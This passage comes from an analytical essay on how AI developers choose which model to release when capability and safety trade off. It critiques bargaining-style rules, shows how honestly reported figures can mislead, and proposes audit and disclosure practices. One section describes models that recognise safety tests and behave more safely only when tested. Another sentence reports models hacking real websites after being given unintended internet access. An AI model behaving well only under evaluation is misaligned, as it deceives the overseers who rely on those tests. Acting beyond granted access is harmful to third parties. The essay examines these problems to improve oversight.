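Symmetry is a fairness condition, and the reason for treating two people alike is that each has a claim to consideration. That reason does not apply to capability and safety. Binois, Picheny and colleagues say their approach assumes all objectives matter equally and would be useless if one took precedence. A developer that adopts the symmetry axiom is therefore judging capability and safety to be equally important.

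Scale invariance suits bargaining because there may be no way to compare one person's benefit with another's. Test scores also have arbitrary units, so the axiom is partly justified here. But it also makes the rule ignore how large the differences in score are. If P, Q and R had safety scores of 94, 94.7 and 95, the best-worst-case rule would still pick Q, giving up 20 points of capability for 0.7 points of safety. The developer needs to know whether that trade is worthwhile, and a scale-invariant rule can't take that into account.

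Individual monotonicity looks more attractive because, with a fixed disagreement point, better safety methods would never lead to a less safe release. The nadir, however, moves when the models change. Suppose the developer also has model J, with scores of (78, 60). The best-worst-case rule still picks Q. Then a new training method improves R from (50, 95) to R′, at (65, 95). The capability part of the nadir rises from 50 to 65, so Q is now only 20% of the way from the nadir to the ideal on capability. J's lower percentage is 36%, so the rule picks J.

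| Model | Scores | Lowest normalized score with R | Lowest normalized score with R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (90, 40) | 0 | 0 |
| J | (78, 60) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Q | (70, 80) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| R or R′ | (50, 95) or (65, 95) | 0 | 0 |

Improving the safest model has lowered the safety of the released model from 80 to 60. The rule also does not select R′ itself, which is 15 points safer than Q and 5 points less capable, because the least capable model on the front always gets a normalized score of 0.

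The nadir is also an odd disagreement point for a company. In bargaining, the disagreement point is what people get when talks fail. A developer that can't decide on a compromise keeps selling its existing model, so that model's scores would be a more natural choice.

The case for the axioms would be stronger if the choice were an actual negotiation, for example between a product team and a safety team. Binois, Habbal and Picheny describe a version in which each player controls some of the design variables, and the outcome of playing separately becomes the disagreement point. A company could similarly split decisions about training data and safeguards between its teams. A settlement that is fair to both teams could still be bad for the public, who would bear much of the harm but take no part in the negotiation.

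### A model nobody would release changes the choice

Errors in the nadir can also change which model a rule selects. Models G and K from the three-objective example score (80, 80, 75) and (88, 88, 70) on capability, misuse resistance and honesty. The payoff table gives a nadir of (60, 60, 60), but the true nadir is (60, 60, 20) because model E scores 20 on honesty.

| Nadir | G's normalized scores | K's normalized scores | G's lowest | K's lowest | Choice |
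|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | G |
| True | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6875 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 | K |

The other four models have a lowest score of 0 or less with either nadir, so the choice is always between G and K. Finding E changes the choice from G to K, though neither model has changed and hardly anyone would release E. The change is also perverse, because discovering a very dishonest model leads the developer to release the less honest of the two. This happens because E extends the honesty scale downwards, so K's honesty of 70 scores higher on it.

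The rule is working as intended here. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) derives the two-person solution from axioms under which raising a person's disagreement outcome doesn't leave them worse off. By the same logic, lowering the honesty nadir tends to lower the honesty of the choice. The rule picks K when the honesty nadir is below 40 and G when it is above 40. A trade-off bound of 20 excludes E and puts the nadir at 60, so a developer could decide the release by choosing the bound.

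Nash's older bargaining solution includes an axiom meant to rule out such effects. Under this axiom, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option that nobody picks should not change the choice among the others. Nash's solution is the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point, which is K with either nadir as that point. But the axiom assumes that the disagreement point stays fixed. If the honesty nadir rose above about 65, G would have the larger product.

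Defenders of the line rule can reply that its errors are small. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization* proves that on a smooth front, a slight change in one part of the nadir moves each score of the chosen point by less than that change, on the normalized scale. The reversal fits this pattern, since the nadir moved by 40 points and the released model's scores changed by 8, 8 and 5. This is reassuring only if a 5-point change in honesty doesn't matter.

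### Hidden weights

A rule without stated weights still has to compare gains on different objectives. Wierzbicki, in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, concludes that any point in the space of scores, ideal or not, can replace weights in such methods. A developer that picks a reference point is also picking weights. One point of honesty counts as much as one point of capability with the payoff-table nadir, but only half as much with the true nadir, because the honesty range is then twice as long.

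The choice of scale can decide which option wins. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl prove that if the smallest-largest-shortfall rule measures from a reference point slightly better than the ideal, some set of weights makes any given Pareto-optimal option a winner. For P, Q and R on their original scales, measured from the ideal itself, the rule picks P if a point of capability counts more than 2.75 times as much as a point of safety, R if it counts less than 0.375 times as much, and Q in between. Normalizing sets this ratio at 55/40, or 1.375, based only on the spread of the candidates' scores.

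Scales can also differ in shape. Binois, Picheny and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of one objective doesn't change which points are on the front but moves the compromise along it. They add that a less cooperative player might use such a transformation to influence the result. For example, a model L with scores of (68, 90) would give half as many harmful answers as Q, with 2 points less capability. Safety on the same test can reasonably be reported in percentage points or on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the failure rate counts equally. The best-worst-case rule prefers Q to L by 0.50 to 0.45 with percentage points, but prefers L to Q by 0.45 to 0.44 with the logarithmic scale.

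Binois, Picheny and colleagues propose replacing scores with ranks, so that such transformations have no effect. Each model's score on an objective becomes the share of all the options that it matches or beats. The result depends on how many models of each kind are on the list. Among P, Q, L and R, Q and L tie under the rank version. Adding a slightly worse copy of P makes Q the winner, while adding a slightly worse copy of R instead makes L the winner. Binois, Picheny and colleagues consider it difficult to manipulate the result this way when nobody knows in advance where the best scores lie, but a developer with a folder of saved checkpoints could do it easily.

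Yoon warns that rankings can also conflict depending on which distance measure is used and whether the aim is to approach the ideal or avoid its opposite. With the payoff-table nadir, K is closer to the ideal than G at $p = 1$, 2 and 3, but G is closer at $p = 4$ and above. A developer could therefore select either model by changing the exponent $p$, which few readers would question.

The choice of which objectives to list also affects how much each one counts. At $p = 1$, the shortfalls of P, Q and R add up to 1, 0.77 and 1, so Q has the smallest total and is chosen. If the developer splits capability into two tests that give identical scores, the totals become 1, 1.27 and 2, and P is chosen. If it splits safety instead, they become 2, 1.05 and 1, and R is chosen.

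Splitting tests doesn't affect the best-worst-case rule's choice, but adding a trivial test can. If P, Q and R score 91, 90 and 92 on a politeness test, Q comes last, so its lowest normalized score drops to 0, the same as P's and R's. Imai's tie-break then picks R.

A test of whether a compromise is balanced can itself depend on weights. *Safety Game* (2025) presents a method for choosing a language model's answers so that they are both helpful and safe. To check the balance, it uses a separate model that predicts scores on 19 objectives and combines them into one number. A different combination could have ranked the methods differently.

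### The case for a fixed rule

The defenders' best reply is that people also use hidden weights when they choose by judgement, and a published rule at least lets others repeat the calculation. *CrystalMO-TuRBO* (2026) uses the closest-to-ideal rule to choose one crystal structure that fits both X-ray and neutron measurements. It defends the rule as transparent, reproducible, independent of scale and free of user-defined weights. It applies the rule only after constructing the front, so the rule can't bias the search.

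The claim that the method is free of weights is too strong, for the reasons above. Changing a scale's unit or zero doesn't affect the choice, but other changes of scale can. The method is reproducible, though, and for an AI developer that may matter more. If a company fixes the tests, scales, exponent, list of eligible models and tie-break before it sees any results, it can't adjust them afterwards to favour the model its sales team wants. Fixing the rule alone isn't enough, because the company could still get its preferred result by adding checkpoints or splitting a test in two.

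A fixed rule will sometimes choose badly, as it does when R′ makes it pick J. The developer would then want to override it, and doing so would reveal the developer's priorities. For example, releasing K after the rule picked G would show that the developer values gaining 8 points each in capability and misuse resistance more than keeping 5 points of honesty.

Choosing between G and K is much easier than stating a general rate of exchange, so a developer could ask its decision-makers to choose directly, as interactive methods do. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a language-model interface for such methods. Decision-makers who can choose when shown both options have little need for a rule that treats them as having no preference.

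### Strict priority and safety thresholds

A developer that believes safety matters more than capability could give safety strict priority. It would release the safest model and use capability only to break ties. Among P, Q and R, it would release R. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so the developer needs neither the nadir nor a common scale.

The drawback of strict priority is that no gain in capability can justify even the smallest loss of safety. If the developer could also make a model with scores of (10, 95.1), following strict priority would mean giving up 40 points of capability for a tenth of a point of safety, a difference that measurement noise could easily produce. If the list included Z, the model that refuses everything, the developer would have to pick Z.

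Something similar has happened in practice. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares rules for choosing among saved checkpoints of image classifiers. Some rules rank checkpoints only by calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On one dataset, two of these rules picked the checkpoint from before training began in about 95% of runs, even though its accuracy was only 2 to 3%. A model with such low accuracy can still be well calibrated if its confidence is equally low.

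Requiring a minimum accuracy solved the problem and still left more than one checkpoint to choose from in 391 of 540 runs. In 264 of those 391, the study's combined rule picked a checkpoint other than the most accurate one. The combined rule, which uses two measures of reliability, did not clearly beat rules that use one. An AI developer could likewise set a minimum capability and release the safest model above it. With a minimum of 60, that model is Q.

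A safety threshold instead sets a minimum for safety and picks the most capable model above it. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, calls this the dominant approach to the tension between helpfulness and safety. A threshold of 75 picks Q, with or without Z. When R improves to R′, the threshold still picks Q and strict priority picks R′, so the release doesn't become less safe under either rule. A new model at (85, 76) would replace Q under the threshold and lower safety by 4 points, but no new model could lower the release's safety below 75.

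Both rules also satisfy the independence axiom that the nadir-based rules violate. If the developer requires at least 75 for misuse resistance and 65 for honesty, then maximizes capability, it releases K whether or not E exists. If it instead requires 72 for honesty, it releases G. The developer's view of honesty still decides the outcome, but readers can find that view in the policy and dispute it.

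A developer can also combine thresholds with a compromise rule. Binois, Picheny and colleagues suggest using each player's limit of acceptance as the disagreement point instead of the nadir. With minimums of 60, 60 and 50 for the three objectives, the lowest normalized scores are 0.5 for G and 0.4 for K, so G wins. With an honesty minimum of 30, K wins by 0.57 to 0.5. As with the nadir, the result depends on whether the reference value for honesty is above or below 40. But the developer now has to choose that value openly, and a bad model like E can't change it.

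Yin and colleagues go a step further in their method for training agents. After discarding corrections below the minimum levels and those off the front, they score the rest by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i z_i - \lambda \max_i \; w_i (1 - z_i),$$

where the $z_i$ are a correction's four scores, the $w_i$ are weights that depend on the type of task, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the worst weighted shortfall counts. The formula combines a weighted sum with the best-worst-case idea. It makes no claim to neutrality, and anyone who disagrees with the balance can see which number to change.

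## How accurate figures can mislead, and what an honest report would contain

Most people who read a developer's safety report want to know whether making its models more capable has made them less safe. They can't tell from the ideal and nadir points alone, because these describe the models the developer could have released and leave out the one it did release. Both points can improve on every objective even when the released model is much less safe than the previous one.

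Suppose the developer in the running example releases Q, then trains a second generation of three models and releases the most capable of them.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | P (90, 40) | P2 (98, 50), released |
| Intermediate model | Q (70, 80), released | Q2 (88, 82) |
| Safest model | R (50, 95) | R2 (60, 97) |
| Ideal point | (90, 95) | (98, 97) |
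| Nadir point | (50, 40) | (60, 50) |

The ideal point rises by 8 points on capability and 2 on safety, and the nadir point rises by 10 on both. The developer could truthfully announce that its whole range of models had become safer and more capable. But the released model's safety score has dropped from 80 to 50, so it complies with 2.5 times as many harmful requests as before.

The developer could have avoided this loss by choosing Q2, which scores 18 points higher than Q on capability and 2 points higher on safety. Instead it chose P2, which scores 10 points higher than Q2 on capability but 32 points lower on safety. A fair answer to the reader's question therefore needs to compare P2 with both the previous release and the alternatives available at the time.

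Publishing each release's position between the nadir and ideal points would reveal the change. Q was 50% of the way to the ideal on capability and 73% on safety, while P2 is at 100% and 0%. But positions from different generations are not comparable. Q2 would have been at 68% on safety, lower than Q, even though it refuses more harmful requests.

Reporting only the ideal and nadir points can also hide a change in the developer's priorities. Suppose the developer trades capability for safety at a constant rate within each generation. A reader who knows the two points and the released model's scores can then infer that the developer valued a point of safety at between 0.5 and about 1.3 points of capability in the first generation, and at no more than 38/47, or about 0.81, in the second. These ranges overlap, so its priorities may not have changed. A reader who also knows about Q2 can lower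 the second limit to 10/32, or about 0.31, and the ranges no longer overlap. Either the developer now cares less about safety relative to capability, or something outside the scores, such as pressure from a competitor, affected the decision.

### Moving the points without a false number

A developer can also shift the ideal and nadir points while reporting every score correctly. One way is to add a poor extreme, like model F in the earlier example. If the developer trains P2 a little further on programming and includes the resulting model, with scores of (98.5, 10), the safety nadir falls from 50 to 10 and P2's position on safety rises from 0% to 46%.

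Training fewer models can make a sacrifice look smaller. Without R2, the ideal point would be (98, 82), and the developer would appear to have given up at most 32 points of safety instead of 47. Without R2 and Q2, P2 would be the only model, so the ideal and nadir points would coincide and the developer would seem to have given up nothing.

Leaving out an objective can hide the worst result. The earlier example with three objectives included model E, which scores 90 on capability, 90 on misuse resistance and 20 on honesty. If the developer releases E and reports only the first two objectives, the nadir is (60, 60) and E is 75% of the way to the ideal on both. Averaging misuse resistance and honesty into one safety score has a similar effect. E then scores 55 on safety, while model A scores 60 and is more capable, so E drops off the front. The safety nadir becomes 60, and readers can't tell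 from it that honesty can fall to 20.

The choice of scale matters too. P2, Q2 and R2 comply with 50%, 18% and 3% of harmful requests. On a logarithmic scale of these rates, Q2 is 36% of the way from nadir to ideal instead of 68%, so rejecting Q2 looks like a smaller loss. The developer could also double the test's length by adding requests so blatant that every model refuses them. The safety scores would then be 75, 91 and 98.5, and their range would halve although no model had changed.

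### Safety tests that track capability

The choice of safety test can hide a trade-off completely. Suppose the developer measures safety with a quiz about which requests are dangerous, and P2, Q2 and R2 score 95, 91 and 84 because more capable models know more. P2 then dominates the others, so the ideal and nadir points coincide at (98, 95) and there seems to be no trade-off.

Some real tests come close to this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The researchers combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score and calculated how strongly safety benchmarks correlated with it across chat models. Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy people's preferences, which researchers often use to measure alignment, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with the capability score. Capability benchmarks correlate with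 one another at about 0.68 on average, so these two were about as closely related to capability as another capability benchmark would be.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It found that rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias benchmark.

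A test with such a correlation can still be useful. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents, and a developer should be able to report that benefit. The problem arises when such a test is the only safety objective. Other tests are less correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures AI agents' tendency towards unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used measure of general capability.

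The choice of test can make a large difference even among real models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from eight developers on three benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. The table below shows the ideal and nadir points calculated from their results, with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as the capability objective. All scores are percentages.

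| Safety objective | Ideal | Nadir | Models on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, harmless records recognized | (77.2, 97) | (77.2, 97) | o3-mini |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | (77.2, 85) | (59.1, 76) | o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| InjecAgent | (77.2, 94) | (50.3, 87) | o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano |
| AgentHarm | (77.2, 89) | (30.4, 77) | o3-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude-3-Haiku, Llama-3.1-8B |

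By the first measure, OpenAI's o3-mini is best on both objectives. By the last, it is the least safe model on the front, and switching to the safest would lower capability from 77.2 to 30.4. However, AgentHarm may exaggerate the trade-off, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets a good safety score. The safest model on this test is also the second weakest of the 18 in science.

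A safety measure can correlate weakly with capability and still show no trade-off on the front. Scores for recognizing harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16 with scores for general knowledge, yet the same model scored highest on both. This can happen because the correlation reflects every model, while the front depends on only a few leading ones.

R-Judge's headline score has a different weakness. Known as F1, it combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

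$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690.$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores than a model would get by raising the alarm every time, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer using F1 could therefore make a model look safer by training it to always raise the alarm.

The choice of models can also make two goals seem to conflict by chance. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those better at recognizing harmless records tended to be worse at resisting harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, so a developer that chose which seven to report could easily create an apparent trade-off.

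### Models that recognize tests

A safety score may correctly measure behaviour that occurs only in tests. Suppose P2 recognizes 70% of the test requests as tests and refuses all of those, but refuses only half of the rest. Its measured safety is

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 50 = 85,$$

although it would refuse only 50% of harmful requests from real users. With measured scores of (98, 85), P2 dominates Q2, the safety nadir rises from 50 to 85, and the range of safety scores shrinks from 47 points to 12. If more capable models recognize tests more often, the error is largest for the models whose capability a developer most wants to sell.

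The size of this effect in current models is disputed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, raised the concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of being tested may have weakened the alignment results for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that the problem only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model really were dangerously misaligned. More tests of the same kind can't easily answer that objection, because a model that was hiding something would have the strongest reason to look for signs of testing. Properly monitored pilot use inside the company, which thezvi considers valuable, gives more independent evidence.

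### Redaction and METR's review of the August report

A recent example of an accurate but unhelpful figure concerns the speed of research at Anthropic. The company has a threshold for automated research, which a model can meet if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than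 "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" suggests that the company was clearly below its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier review (2026) of the same section in the February report also accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

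Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the November review, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's remark that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

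Even the evidence that METR could publish depends on which models it counts. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, though the unreleased models rule this out.

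An ideal point based only on public models would have the same gap. Anthropic's August report describes "Model 2", which the company uses only internally. thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Leaving out Model 2 would lower the ideal on that test by at least 8 points.

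The number of redactions doesn't show how open a developer has been, because it also depends on what the reviewer saw. In September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and could edit the published summary. In October, Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own Risk Report. In November, METR had far more access, and far more evidence was removed from the public version.

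### What an auditor would need

An auditor checking the ideal and nadir points would first need the developer to fix its objectives. Before training begins, the developer should give the auditor a plan that names the tests, the scoring rules, the scales, any minimum scores or trade-off bound, and the number of attempts an attacker gets. The number of attempts matters because repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of success, the safeguard stops 95% of single attempts but has only about a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend setting attempt limits beforehand and tying evaluations to fixed versions of a model. They also advise against combining capability, safe behaviour and disclosure into one safety score.

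Fixed tests become less useful over time, however. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped distinguishing between the top models. A developer that could never change its tests would eventually report ties, and it might also train its models to pass those tests. Developers should therefore be able to change their tests if they explain the changes and report results from the old and new tests side by side for one generation.

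That is one reason to keep old checkpoints. If the developer still has Q when it adopts a new safety test, it can run the test on both Q and P2, and readers can see whether safety fell between the two releases. Without Q, a change of test would prevent this comparison, perhaps in a year when the result would reflect badly on the company. Saved checkpoints also let an auditor rerun a test whose result is in doubt.

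The auditor would also need a log of all training runs, including failures and models the developer never meant to release, so that the developer couldn't quietly drop Q2 from the list. To check that the log is complete, the auditor could compare it with records of the company's computing use. This would reveal a large missing run, but if the developer had made Q2 by giving P2 a short round of safety training, the missing computing time might be too small to notice.

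Anthropic already has a reason to keep such a log, because it plans to gather records of all its critical AI development activities in one place. It plans to use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles. But keeping records is not enough. thezvi reports that Anthropic gave models unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, including three in which the models hacked real websites, and discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

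A log cannot contain models that the developer avoided training, so the auditor should be able to request a few extra runs, such as one that maximizes safety while keeping capability above an agreed minimum. The developer would pay for these runs, so the number of requests would need a limit.

The auditor should also retest the models independently, using questions the developer has never seen. With two objectives, the released model and the two extremes matter most, because their scores determine the ideal and nadir points and the release's position. Retesting a random selection of the other checkpoints would help catch a good compromise whose score the developer had understated. If 5 of 100 checkpoints had false scores, retesting 10 at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one.

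Much of this appears feasible. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute. It couldn't have retested the models because, as Brinsa notes, it neither requested nor received access to them. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

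### Secrecy and security

Developers have serious reasons to resist such an audit. Every saved checkpoint is another model that someone could steal, and some would lack safeguards. A detailed training log would be valuable to competitors and hostile governments. Auditors can reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's systems without taking copies, and developers can store old checkpoints offline, but insiders would remain a risk. It may therefore be sensible to keep only the Pareto-optimal models and a sample of the rest, and to delete most of those once the auditor has finished with the next generation.

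The auditor can see more than the public. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) redacted text that would directly raise the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal review team and METR saw everything it removed and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. The same arrangement could work for the ideal and nadir points, and the auditor could state publicly whether any redaction affects them. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays it and whether the developer can veto its statement.

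How much disclosure harms a developer commercially depends on which model it releases. If it releases P2, competitors can already test its most capable model, and learning about Q2 and R2 would help them little. If it releases Q2 and holds back P2, disclosure would reveal that it has a more capable model in reserve. Disclosure therefore does more commercial harm to the developer that showed more restraint, which might reasonably ask to delay publication. But a delayed report comes too late to influence the decision. Brinsa makes this objection about disclosure in general, arguing that oversight has to happen after a company makes an advance and before the public hears of it. The auditor could hold the complete figures during that time, and the public could receive them later.

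### Other ways to summarize the trade-off

The most informative summary is the full list of tested Pareto-optimal models with their scores. Readers can use it to compute the ideal and nadir points and every figure below, and to see whether a good compromise was available. With two objectives, readers can already work out the scores of the two extreme models from the ideal and nadir points, so the list discloses only the models in between. With six objectives, the list could include most of the models the developer tested, so it would be hard to read and would disclose much more.

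A developer could instead report only where the released model falls between the two points, as one percentage per objective, without disclosing any scores. But these percentages don't show how safe the model is in absolute terms, and a poor value for either point can inflate them.

A third option is the shadow price of safety, the capability lost for each unit by which a safety requirement becomes stricter. Let $C(\tau)$ be the capability of the best model whose safety score is at least $\tau$:

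$$C(\tau) = \max \{ f_1(x) : x \in X, \; f_2(x) \ge \tau \}, \qquad \lambda(\tau) = -\frac{dC}{d\tau}.$$

The shadow price is $\lambda$. With only three models, $C$ falls in steps, so the developer would report the average price between neighbouring models. Raising the requirement from 50 to 82 in the second generation means replacing P2 with Q2, at a price of

$$\frac{98 - 88}{82 - 50} \approx 0.31$$

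points of capability per point of safety. In the first generation, the developer paid 0.5 per point when it chose Q over P. It later declined to pay 0.31. No other single figure answers the reader's question so directly.

Publishing the shadow price would also come close to revealing the developer's rate of exchange, because it gives the upper limit of 0.31 worked out above. A company that wants to keep its rate private would therefore object, but one that has no settled rate could still publish the shadow price, since the calculation uses only the models' scores.

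On a smooth front, the capability lost per unit of safety gained can vary a great deal from one end to the other. In Young's geometric model of the alignment tax, this shadow price is $\sin\varphi / \sin(\alpha - \varphi)$ for a shift at angle $\varphi$ from the capability direction. It is 0 for the most capable model and 1 halfway along the front, and it grows without limit near the safest model. If real fronts have this shape, a developer that releases its most capable model could have made it slightly safer with almost no loss of capability.

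The last summary, the hypervolume, combines the whole front into one number. With two objectives, it is the area of the region that contains every pair of scores at or below those of some model on the front and above a chosen reference point. From the reference point (0, 0), the first generation has a hypervolume of

$$50 \times 95 + 20 \times 80 + 20 \times 40 = 7{,}150,$$

and the second generation has one of 8,616. Unlike the two points, the hypervolume is larger when a good compromise such as Q2 exists, since it would be only 7,720 without Q2. But it does not depend on which model the developer releases. It rises by about 21% here while the released model's safety falls by 30 points. The size of the increase also depends on the reference point. Measured from the first generation's nadir, the hypervolume more than doubles, from 800 to 1,846. It suits researchers who want to know whether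 training methods have improved, and it is a poor choice for telling the public about a product.

| Summary | First generation, Q released | Second generation, P2 released |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the release on capability and safety | 50%, 73% | 100%, 0% |
| Shadow price of moving to the next safer model | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 7,150 | 8,616 |

A developer with only a few Pareto-optimal models should publish a list of them, along with the shadow price next to its release. If the list is too long or too sensitive to publish, the developer could give it to the auditor and publish the release's scores, its position and the shadow price.

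### A specimen report

A short public report on the second generation could read as follows. The company and all its figures are invented.

> The company has released P2, which solves 98% of the problems in its programming test and refuses 50% of the requests in its test of harmful requests. The previous release, Q, scored 70% and 80% on the same tests, so P2 is more capable and less safe. The company also trained Q2, which improved on both of Q's scores with 88% and 82%, but released P2 because customers wanted better performance on long programming tasks. Choosing P2 over Q2 gained 10 points of capability and lost 32 points of safety, or about 0.31 points of capability for each point of safety. Among the 43 models that qualified for comparison, the only other Pareto-optimal model was R2, with scores of 60% and 97%. The best scores in this group were 98% for capability and 97% for safety,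 and the worst scores on its front were 60% and 50%, so P2 is at the top of the range for capability and at the bottom for safety. The company has not trained every model it could have, and a better compromise may exist. The comparison excludes a version without safeguards, built to measure dangerous capabilities, which scores 99% and 6%. Including it would raise P2's position on safety from 0% to 48% without making P2 any safer. The company gave the tests and the rule for exclusions to an outside auditor before training began. Each test has 500 questions, and with 95% confidence all six scores for P2, Q2 and R2 are within 6 points of their true values on questions of this kind. The auditor examined the log of training runs and retested these three models and ten others with its own questions. The company has withheld details of its training data, and the auditor confirms that they do not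 affect these figures. The company does not know how often P2 recognizes a test, and the tests are too small to measure rare catastrophic failures.
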